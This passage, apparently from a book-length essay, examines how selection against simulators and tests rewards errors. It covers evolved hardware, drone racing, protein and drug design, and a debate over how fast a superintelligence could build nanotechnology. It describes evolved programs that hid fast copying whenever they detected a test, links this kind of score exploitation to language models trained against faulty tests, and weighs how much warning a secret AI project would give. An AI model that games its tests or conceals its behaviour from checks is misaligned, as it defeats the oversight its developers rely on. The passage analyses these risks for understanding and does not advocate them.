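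To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal and silicon involved, but testing it physically required none.

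The circuit also came to depend on the conditions of the test. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which the population had evolved, but its output began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. In a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

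Later accounts have exaggerated the result. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of that chip. Thompson's measurements suggest that the circuit was less sensitive to temperature, and his paper reports no test on a second chip.

A physical test can also reward the wrong thing. Thompson's measuring circuit responded slightly differently to the two tones, so candidates that merely connected the input to the output earned points. Evolution got stuck on these candidates until Thompson recalibrated the score. An earlier scoring rule had failed because it checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, which gave no credit for small improvements.

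### An antenna evolved in a simulator

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three satellites about half a metre across. Each needed small antennas that worked over a wide range of angles. A contractor designed one by conventional methods, while a group led from NASA's Ames Research Center evolved its own. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes two genetic algorithms. One had a population of 200 and evolved short programs that could produce branching arms, using commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". The other had a population of 50, evolved the coordinates of unbranched wires, and ran for at most 100 generations. Both evolved a single arm and made four copies of it, a layout the engineers had chosen from experience.

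The selector was a standard electromagnetic simulator called NEC4. For the branching antennas, the score combined how much of the signal bounced back into the feed line with how strongly the antenna radiated in the required directions. The group expected the simulator to be slightly wrong, so the algorithm aimed for a signal strength of 0.5 decibels when the mission required at least 0. Manufacturing would be imprecise too, so the program scored each design several times, with small random changes to the wire thickness and the joint angles, and kept the worst score.

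The selection used no physical measurements. Engineers built the two best designs and measured the branching one in a reflection-absorbing chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues call it fully compliant with the mission's requirements, but its measured reflection was slightly over the limit. They blamed the test equipment and expected proper matching to fix the problem.

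That antenna never flew. Linden, Hornby and colleagues recount that NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit while the antenna was going through flight tests. The antenna now also had to work straight upwards, where a symmetrical four-arm design sends no signal. The simulator had made no mistake, but the designs had been scored for the old orbit. The group switched to a single arm and gave up branches, which had been hard to build precisely. Within a month they had evolved and built a replacement, which passed its chamber tests, launched on 22 March 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space, and worked for the whole mission.

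On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93%, and one of each reached 80%. This comparison is a little unfair to the contractor, who had aimed for an especially strong signal near the horizon. The first evolved design took about three person-months, compared with five for the conventional one.

A simulator was enough here because physicists have known the equations of electromagnetism since the nineteenth century, and a computer can solve them well for a few bent wires. The measurements behind those equations provided the contact with the world that the information argument requires. Simulating the whole satellite was still too slow, so the engineers modelled its top as an infinite metal plane during selection and checked good designs afterwards on a plane of the right size.

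For a later communications satellite, the group ran up to about 25 million simulated evaluations, which produced 23 finalist designs. Only one exceeded the specification. The group refined it in a more accurate simulator and built it, and laboratory measurements largely agreed with the simulation.

### A drone trained in a corrected simulator

The airflow around a small aircraft at racing speed is much harder to compute than the field around a wire. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous racing drone that flies a course of seven gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. One part of the system estimates where the drone is. A small neural network, with two layers of 128 units, turns that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

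The developers trained this network by reinforcement learning, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. A hundred simulated drones flew in parallel. They earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost reward for crashing. Training took 100 million simulated steps and 50 minutes on one workstation.

The developers used real flight data at two stages. Before training, they fitted the simulator's aerodynamic model to flights on the race track, using motion-capture cameras to work out the forces on the drone, and fitted its motor and battery models to logged measurements. After training, they flew the drone over three full race distances of three laps each, about 50 seconds in all, and recorded how it departed from the simulation. They used these recordings to model the errors in the position estimate and correct the accelerations.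 The network then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. The 50 seconds covers only this final correction, so the total amount of flight data was larger, though still tiny compared with the simulated practice.

The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Swift raced three champion pilots, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, for a total of 15 of 25. Its fastest race beat the best human time by half a second. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although the humans had a camera with four times the frame rate.

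Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and only two from flying more slowly. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Human pilots often recover from a crash, but Swift's developers hadn't trained it to do so. A change in the lighting could also make its gate detection fail.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift's method in simulation with three alternatives: a network trained only in an idealised simulator, one trained with randomised physics and sensor noise, and a conventional controller following the fastest precomputed path. All three alternatives finished the course under ideal conditions. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, none of them completed a lap, while Swift's method always did. Kaufmann and colleagues admit that the comparison isn't entirely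 fair, because the test conditions came partly from the same flight data that Swift had trained on. When they gave the alternatives the same model of sensor noise, all three improved, but only Swift's method finished the course reliably.

| | Thompson's circuit | ST5 antenna | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Voltage measured on the chip | Electromagnetic simulator | Flight simulator fitted to real data |
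| Amount of search | 50 candidates for 5,000 generations | Populations of 200 and 50 for the first design | 100 million simulated steps, then 20 million |
| Real measurement during selection | About 250,000 tests of 5 seconds | None | Flights to fit the simulator, then about 50 seconds to correct it |
| Result | Told the tones apart with 32 cells | Flew in 2006 | Won 15 of 25 races |
| Weak point | Temperature and position on the chip | First design useless after the orbit changed | Crashes, opponents and changes in lighting |

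### What simulators leave out

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the differences between simulated and real robots. It uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between simulator and world, and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a robot's results. The distinction is useful because a simulator can be badly wrong about something that doesn't affect the task.

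Many of the differences are mundane. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real ones bend and vibrate. They rarely model the battery, so a simulated motor can deliver full force when a real one would be short of voltage. Real motors respond late, gears have play, parts wear out and sensors drift as they warm up. Contact is especially difficult to simulate because surfaces deform when a robot hand grips an object, and the object may alternate between sticking and slipping. Fast simulators approximate this contact with a few points and springs.

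*Physical AI* (2026) adds two problems that persist even when the physics and the sensors are right. The robot may meet objects or starting positions that training didn't cover. The simulator may also count a failure as a success, such as a peg that reaches the right depth in a hole but wouldn't hold in a real fixture. Somebody has to compare simulated successes with real ones to notice this second problem, and then change the definition of success to fix it.

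Selection keeps the highest scorers, and a design can score high because of one of these errors. So the errors do more than add noise, and a simulator that is right on average is not good enough.

### Designs that benefit from errors

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of this from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator only approximated motion and was inaccurate for fast movements, and creatures evolved that gained energy from the error by twitching small body parts quickly. Some of the creatures evolved for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air.

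In a later project on soft robots, the simulator saved time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Tiny creatures evolved that sank into the floor between steps. The simulator's correction pushed them back out, so they vibrated along the ground at high speed.

Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. The controllers applied so much force that its value overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded it as zero. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the winning arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next winner broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

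Some of the other surprises involve no error in the physics. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, tall, rigid ones evolved that fell over. A real tower would also move quickly while falling. The error was in the score, as with the peg in the hole, and Sims fixed it by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

The most worrying example for the question of motive comes from Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first, but then rose. Some programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's inputs, which never changed, so they survived the test and copied themselves quickly elsewhere.

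Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Programs now evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks at random, only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and copied faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent in the main environment. A test that removed fast copiers, together with a detectable difference between the test and the main environment, was enough to select for concealment, even though none of these programs had any concept of a test.

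We can't infer from these stories how common such exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases and published 32, chosen from 90 submissions. But we can easily work out how strongly selection should favour errors in general.

### How much of the winner's score is error

Suppose each design has a true quality T, and the selector gives it a score S = T + E, where E is the selector's error. Let T and E be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_E. Then the scores are also normal, with standard deviation √(σ_T² + σ_E²). If the selector picks the best of n designs, the winning score is on average

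√(σ_T² + σ_E²) × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

True quality accounts for a fraction σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_E²) of the variance in scores. With normal distributions, it also accounts on average for that fraction of any particular score. Multiplying the winning score by this fraction gives the winner's expected true quality:

σ_T² / √(σ_T² + σ_E²) × mₙ

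For 1,000 designs, mₙ is about 3.24. If both standard deviations are 1, the winner scores about 4.6 but is worth only about 2.3. A perfect selector would have found a design worth 3.2. The selector's errors average zero over all the designs, so it isn't biased. The winner's error still averages 2.3 because a large positive error helped it to win, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

More search widens the gap between the winning design's score and its true quality. With 10 designs, the winner scores about 2.2 and has a true quality of 1.1. With a million, it scores 6.9 and has a true quality of 3.4. True quality still rises, so with errors like these more search is worthwhile, as long as nobody mistakes the score for the true quality.

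The results change if very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows, which statisticians call a heavy tail. Bugs in simulators produce errors like this. Suppose the numbers are the same as before, except that one design in 500 also triggers a fault that adds 20 points to its score regardless of quality. Among 10 designs the fault hardly matters, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.1. Among 100 it is about 1.5. Among 1,000 there is an 86% chance that at least one design triggers the fault and wins, and the winner's expected quality drops to about 0.6, so testing ten times as many designs produces a worse winner on average.

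After that, the result depends on how the tails of error and true quality compare. If a single fault always adds 20 points, a bigger search eventually finds many designs that trigger it, and true quality again helps decide which of them wins. But if there is always a rarer and larger error to find, as with errors that follow a power law, the winner's expected quality falls back towards the average, because a very high score is then much more likely to come from a very large error than from a very good design. If true quality has the heavier tail, a very high score usually comes from a very good design.

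The calculation treats the designs as independent draws, but evolution and reinforcement learning build on earlier winners. This probably makes the problem worse, because once a design triggers a fault, its descendants inherit the trick and later rounds refine it. The same pressure applies to language models trained against faulty software tests.

### Remedies for the reality gap

Engineers can reduce a simulator's errors by measuring the real robot's mass, friction and delays and putting the values into the simulator. This is called system identification. If the simulator leaves out a mechanism, they can train a correction on the difference between predicted and observed motion, as Swift's developers did. Both methods require some measurements from the real robot, but often not many.

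Another remedy is to vary the simulator. In domain randomisation, a robot trains in many versions of its world, with different masses, friction, lighting and delays, in the hope that reality falls within the range. In the example above, if each design's score is its average over four simulators with independent errors, σ_E falls from 1 to 0.5 and the winner's true worth rises from 2.3 to about 2.9. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the versions share, such as the lack of bending if every simulator treats limbs as rigid. Keeping the worst of several scores, as the antenna designers did, is stricter, because a design then gets an undeserved high score only if errors favour it in every version.

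Aljalbout and colleagues count champion-level drone racing among the successes of domain randomisation. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, write that they did not randomise the drone's physics during training and used real data instead. Test conditions can also be varied without a simulator. Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the winner couldn't depend on the quirks of a single chip.

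Developers can also keep more than one of the designs selected in simulation. Lehman and colleagues describe how Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a wide range of simulated gaits for a six-legged robot. After losing the use of a leg or a motor, the robot chose among them through a few trials in the real world, finding one that worked in under two minutes.

Real tests are particularly valuable late in the process. If engineers build the ten highest-scoring designs out of the 1,000 and measure them accurately, the best of the ten is worth about 3.0 on average, close to the 3.2 of a perfect selector. With the 20-point fault, about two of the ten would owe their high scores to the fault, and the measurements would reveal this. So a process with very little real-world testing can do almost as well as one with a great deal, provided the final choice depends on the real tests.

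Researchers can judge a simulator by running the same control programs in simulation and in reality and correlating the results. In the formula above, the winner's true quality equals this correlation times σ_T times mₙ, so the correlation is the fraction of the possible improvement that selection will achieve. But researchers usually measure the correlation on ordinary programs, and a long search ends with extreme ones, for which the simulator may be much less reliable.

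### Recent robots and learned world models

By 2025, simulators could run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Aljalbout and colleagues credit this with breakthroughs in walking over rough ground, agile flight and handling objects, including assembly tasks. They say deformable materials, contact and realistic camera images remain difficult to simulate. For handling objects, developers increasingly combine simulated and real training data, which works better than simulation alone.

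They can also build the simulator from recordings. Some systems reconstruct a room from camera images and estimate how its doors and drawers move, though considerable errors remain. A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict what a robot will observe next from what it has observed so far and what it does. A control program can practise on these predictions without any hand-written physics. Aljalbout and colleagues cite recent work by Krinner and colleagues, who used such a model for high-speed drone racing from camera images. Krinner and colleagues made training more efficient by giving the system exact information about the drone's state, which it would not have in flight.

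World models can capture effects for which nobody has a workable equation, as Thompson's chip did, provided the effects show up in the recordings. Where the recordings contain little data, the model extrapolates. Training steers the control program towards whatever the model predicts will produce the most reward, and some of the highest predictions will be wrong extrapolations about situations the robot has never been in.

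*Physical AI* notes that errors also build up when each action affects what the robot faces next. For instance, if the gap between prediction and reality grows by 5% at each step, it is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

Aljalbout and colleagues report that world models trained to be accurate around the most successful behaviour outperform those trained to be equally accurate everywhere. But the successful behaviour changes as the robot improves, so the model needs new recordings from the places that the latest version of the robot reaches.

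Even with an ordinary simulator, the last stage of the survey's method is to test the result in the real environment, then correct the simulator and train again. A developer who repeats this for months is still using trial and error in the world, although nearly all the trials take place inside a computer.

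## Medicines, proteins and nanotechnology: how far design can go without experiments

The engineers who evolved NASA's antenna took no measurements during selection, because a computer can solve the equations for a few bent wires. Swift's developers needed some flight data because airflow is harder to compute. Living cells are much harder to simulate than either. A human cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and nobody has measured the rates of most of the reactions among them. No simulator can reliably predict what a new drug will do to a patient. That makes medicine the hardest test of internal selection. If computers could produce working drugs without laboratory experiments, they could design almost anything that way.

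AI systems can't yet develop medicines, proteins or nanotechnology without experiments. The dispute is about how many experiments a much more capable system would need, and how long they would take.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, uses the word "thinkism" for the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he argues against a scenario in which an AI smarter than any human learns to design new proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories, and two days later has molecular machinery that can build better machinery. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

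Kelly argues that nobody knows how cells age, and that reading all the scientific literature wouldn't reveal it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Collecting them requires experiments on living organisms, which take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed. A simulated cell can run faster, but somebody still has to test the simulation against real cells. Kelly also claims that people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would learn nothing new about physics without a particle collider.

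Kelly's claim about physics is too strong, since old data often contain results that nobody has noticed. The rest of his argument is more careful than the word "thinkism" suggests. He expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and objects only to the idea that results would be instant.

### Anissimov's reply

The futurist Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) by asking how much data a conclusion requires and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to.

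Science may need less data than we think. Anissimov points to discoveries that came much later than they could have. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight took place in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. He also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information.

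The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks because the participants already knew his face. They needed the 168 bits only to pick it out from the other faces they remembered. Someone who had never seen Napoleon could not have painted his portrait from 42 pixels. The example shows how much people can do with a little new data when they already know a lot. This is promising for an AI that has read most of the scientific literature, although somebody had to collect that knowledge first.

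Anissimov is more convincing on speed. Researchers can speed up experiments, use less material, run many at once, and choose more useful ones. He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. But he accepts that even a superintelligence would need physical experiments to check its models.

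Kelly and Anissimov agree that experiments are necessary, but disagree about how many are needed and how long they would take. Running experiments in parallel lets more of them be done at once, but doesn't make each one faster. A thousand robots can test a thousand drugs at the same time, but if the tests measure a drug's effects after a month, they still take a month.

### An apple in three frames

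Yudkowsky made a more ambitious case for inference in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about a month and a half, humanity has received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of another universe. More pictures follow every ten years, and people use them to work out much of that universe's physics. Its inhabitants, who are slow and not very bright, are simulating the humans' universe. The humans eventually get onto the inhabitants' computer network, read their physics papers, and design molecular machines that the inhabitants' laboratories unwittingly help to build.

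Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He acknowledges that one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that it carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

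A computational physicist who writes as titotal has replied that three frames would not be enough to deduce either Newton's theory of gravity or Einstein's. A rough calculation supports this. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are about one part in a billion, but a picture a thousand pixels high fixes the apple's position only to about one part in a thousand. The frames therefore can't favour one theory over the other, just as mazes with only red doors can't favour the right goal. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that he only said the AI would consider relativity, but an engineer needs to know which hypothesis is correct.

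Experiments matter more in the story than its moral suggests. The third picture forces the physicists to make a major revision to their best theory, and the humans learn a great deal from experiments that the other universe's scientists have already done. They also have half a billion years to think, which pass in three days for the simulators. In any case, an AI with internet access can look up general relativity, but not how an untested molecule behaves in a human liver.

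### Learning from other people's experience

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asks how far prediction can replace experience. He concludes from research on human experts that skill depends on feedback. Weather forecasters become good at prediction because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers mostly don't become good at it.

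But feedback can come from records. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move, look it up, and try to understand what they missed. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, guessing each reply and then checking it. Sotala thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without interacting with the outside world, but would probably need new experiments for physics.

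He accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. People may still be far from those limits. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

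This argument is persuasive for fields with good records, such as chess, where players can look up a grandmaster's move because the grandmaster played it. A new drug has no record of its effects in patients until a patient takes it. Records of other drugs help, but how much depends on how similar those drugs are to the new one.

### Four reasons to experiment

People do experiments for at least four reasons: they don't know the laws, they don't know the particular facts, the calculation is too large to carry out, or their model contains an error. More intelligence helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

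Physicists built colliders because they didn't know the laws that govern particles. A better theorist can propose the right law from fewer observations but still needs some. This limit hardly matters for medicine, because the known laws of physics already cover the chemistry of the body.

Particular facts matter much more. The laws of physics allow countless kinds of living thing, and evolution happened to produce the ones that exist. Those laws don't determine the sequence of a human gene or which impurities are in a given block of silicon. Intelligence helps people find clues in existing records and choose the most informative measurement. But if the records contain no clue, intelligence can't supply the missing fact, because processing data can't add information about the world that the data lacks (the data-processing inequality).

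The amount of calculation required is a different sort of problem. Physicists know the equation that governs electrons, but solving it exactly is infeasible for almost any useful material. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons. If space is divided into only 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so a full description of their joint state contains 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

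Physicists use approximations instead. The computing time for one fast method grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one with the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the fast method takes a minute and the accurate one 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, fewer than a typical protein has, the fast method takes about two years and the accurate one 19,000. Measuring a sample may take an afternoon, so in such cases an experiment is the fastest way to get the answer to the calculation.

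This is probably where intelligence can help most, because a better method may need far less computation. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that some systems have no general shortcut, so a person or an AI has to do an irreducible amount of computation to find out what they will do.

Finally, a designer may be wrong about something without suspecting it, and so not know to measure it. Such an error shows up only when a prediction fails. More intelligent designers make fewer of these errors, but they can't find all of them by consulting the model that contains them. They may also search through more candidates and so find more that score well because the model is wrong, as happened with the simulated creatures that gained energy from errors in the simulator's physics. Even a very good designer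 therefore needs to test the final design in the world.

### Building with single atoms

The sharpest dispute about these limits concerns molecular machines. Eric Drexler proposed in a 1991 thesis that tiny manipulators in molecular-scale factories could assemble products molecule by molecule. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that began in the early 2000s, wanted to build a version that might fit on a desktop. It would turn simple raw materials such as natural gas into atomically precise products made of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could build such machines quickly by ordering proteins that assemble into a cruder first generation.

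titotal (2023), in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, tells what happened when the collaboration tried. It planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly everyone involved was a theorist. One of their papers simulated about the smallest possible step, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and withdraws. Bonding them is easy. The trouble is that withdrawing the tool takes less energy if the carbon comes away with it. In the simulation, a tool with germanium at its tip failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon one failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium tool worked every time.

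When two simulations of a single step give success rates of 20% and 100%, an experiment is needed to find the real rate. The one experimental group on the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Preparing the surface took a lot of work, and whenever the microscope's tip lost its atomic structure, the group had to restore it on a metal sample and then move it back. They switched to silicon and had more success. The project stopped because nobody could see the diamond surface well enough to tell whether the carbon would stay put, as the theorists had worried it might not.

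In the discussion under the essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that this history of ordinary human research doesn't establish what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He thinks they would come up with good ideas easily, and that either computing power or experimental data would limit their progress. He guesses there is about a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, and about a 5% chance of one made of diamond.

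titotal expects experiments to be the limit. If the AI relies on human laboratory staff, it works at their pace. If it wants an automated laboratory instead, people have to build one first, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks it might take less than a year, or a couple of years, if a whole country were cooperating. Both say that their figures are guesses.

They disagree less about chemistry than one might expect, since both are at least 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. titotal is right that enthusiasts have a poor forecasting record. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. But that mainly shows how slowly people have progressed. A superintelligence's progress seems to depend largely on how quickly it could get a good laboratory.

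### What AlphaFold learned from the laboratory

Protein folding featured in the scenario that Kelly attacked, and computers have since made much progress on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, its typical error was about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly three for the next best method.

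AlphaFold avoids most of the computation that the physics would require because it does not simulate the folding. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers opened in 1971 with seven structures. By the time of AlphaFold, the archive held structures for around 100,000 different proteins, and determining a single one could take a laboratory months or years.

AlphaFold also uses the results of natural selection. For each protein, it compares the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded shape, because a change in one has to suit the other. Organisms in which the two didn't fit tended to leave fewer descendants. Its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

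AlphaFold is a good example of what Sotala had in mind. It lets researchers get many protein structures without a new experiment, but only because it draws on fifty years of laboratory work and a few billion years of evolution.

### How many designed proteins work

Designing a protein that doesn't exist in nature is a harder test, because it has no family of relatives to compare. A common task is to design one that binds to a chosen target, as antibodies do. *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (Cao and colleagues, 2022) relied mainly on calculations of physical energy. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson and colleagues, 2023) used a neural network, trained on known structures, that turns random noise into a protein shape step by step. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), from the company Chai Discovery,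 addressed antibody design, which is harder because antibodies bind with flexible loops.

| | Designs tested in the laboratory | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2022 | 15,000 to 100,000 for each of 12 targets | Usually well under 1% |
| Watson and colleagues, 2023 | 95 for each of 5 targets | 19%, or about 90 of 475 |
| Chai Discovery, 2025 | Up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets | 16%, with at least one success for 26 targets |

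The targets and the criteria for success differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for those differences to explain. To be 95% sure of finding at least one design that works, a laboratory must test about 3,000 if each has a 0.1% chance of working, but only 15 if each has a 19% chance.

Part of the gain came from better selection inside the computer. Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, found that the success rate rose nearly tenfold when they discarded designs that AlphaFold or a similar program predicted were unlikely to fold and bind as intended. These trained models identified designs more likely to work in the real world without any laboratory tests of the new designs.

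Chai Discovery's batches of antibodies failed completely for half of the targets. If every antibody had an independent 16% chance of working, a batch of 20 would fail completely only 3% of the time. Designs for the same target evidently tend to succeed or fail together, presumably because the model is wrong about something they share. Testing more designs from the same model therefore helps much less than the average hit rate suggests.

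Besides binding to its target, a useful medicine has to reach the right tissue, avoid acting on other proteins, last long enough in the body and do more good than harm. For most of these requirements, there is no collection of experimental data comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

### Rentosertib

The drug rentosertib shows how much time better design can save. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI software used biological data and publications to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another program proposed molecules that might block it. Chemists then made and tested some of them. It often takes several years to get from finding a target to choosing a drug candidate. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took about 18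 months for rentosertib.

The drug then went through the usual trials. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. This is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 18 patients.

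The company announced its candidate in early 2021, after one and a half years of computer-aided design. A Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, began about five and a half years later, in September 2026, and has yet to finish. If an AI had designed the same molecule instantly, patients would get it only 18 months sooner.

This supports Kelly, though not entirely for the reason Kelly gave. Patients in the earlier trial took the drug for 12 weeks, so waiting for the body to respond accounts for only a small part of the years since 2021. Much of the rest went on animal tests, recruiting patients, analysing results, raising money and getting permission. A better-organised company could shorten some of that, but doctors would still have to wait a year to learn whether a drug slows lung damage over a year.

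A better designer could save more time by avoiding failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, often because they are ineffective or harmful. If computers could predict even half of these failures, companies would need far fewer trials for each successful drug. But prediction is weakest for these failures, because it depends on facts about the human body that nobody has recorded.

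### Fewer experiments and less warning

The evidence supports a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly argued against. Better designers need fewer experiments, choose them better and run many at once, but they still need some in most of medicine and materials science.

How long the experiments take depends mainly on the number of rounds, since researchers need the results of one round to plan the next. Suppose a problem requires 1,000 experiments of two weeks each. They take about 38 years if run one after another, but only 20 weeks if run in ten rounds of 100 at a time. If a better designer needs only three rounds, the work takes six weeks. Even a far more intelligent designer can't make a two-week experiment finish in a day, unless somebody finds a quicker experiment that answers the same question.

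The number of experiments an AI needs affects warning time, the period between the first visible sign that it is developing a dangerous ability and the moment it can use that ability. An AI that needs experiments also needs equipment, materials and usually people, all of which others might notice. titotal thinks we would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping a secret nanotechnology project, if we bothered to look. That seems fair for a project that needs a new kind of laboratory and years of failed experiments. It is less reassuring when a few dozen tests are enough, because commercial laboratories already run thousands of experiments for customers they never meet, and they can't tell from a small order of proteins what it is for.

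A higher success rate for designs is good for medicine, but it also gives less warning of dangerous designs, because there is less laboratory work for somebody to notice. When the rate rises from 0.1% to 19%, that work shrinks by a factor of about 200.

Laboratory work also wouldn't reveal abilities that an AI can develop without it. Sotala points out that an AI could concentrate on the fields that are quickest to master, and that these alone could give it enough capability. In software and mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution in seconds, so an AI may get through thousands of rounds of trial and error in a day.

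## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs improved by automated selection

In May 2025, two research groups published systems that apply this kind of fast trial and error to computer programs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves algorithms for mathematics and engineering. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, improves its own code. Both literally count as evolution in Lewontin's sense. Programs that score better on an automatic test get more descendants, and the mutations come from an unusual source, a large language model.

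### How AlphaEvolve works

To start a run, a person describes the problem, supplies a working program (which can be very crude), and marks the parts of it that may change. The person also writes an evaluator, code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores.

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the controlling software picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A language model replies with changes to the parent's code. The software applies them, and the evaluator runs the resulting child program. The tests get harder in stages, so a bad child fails early and uses little computing time. A promising child enters the database with its scores and can become a parent itself.

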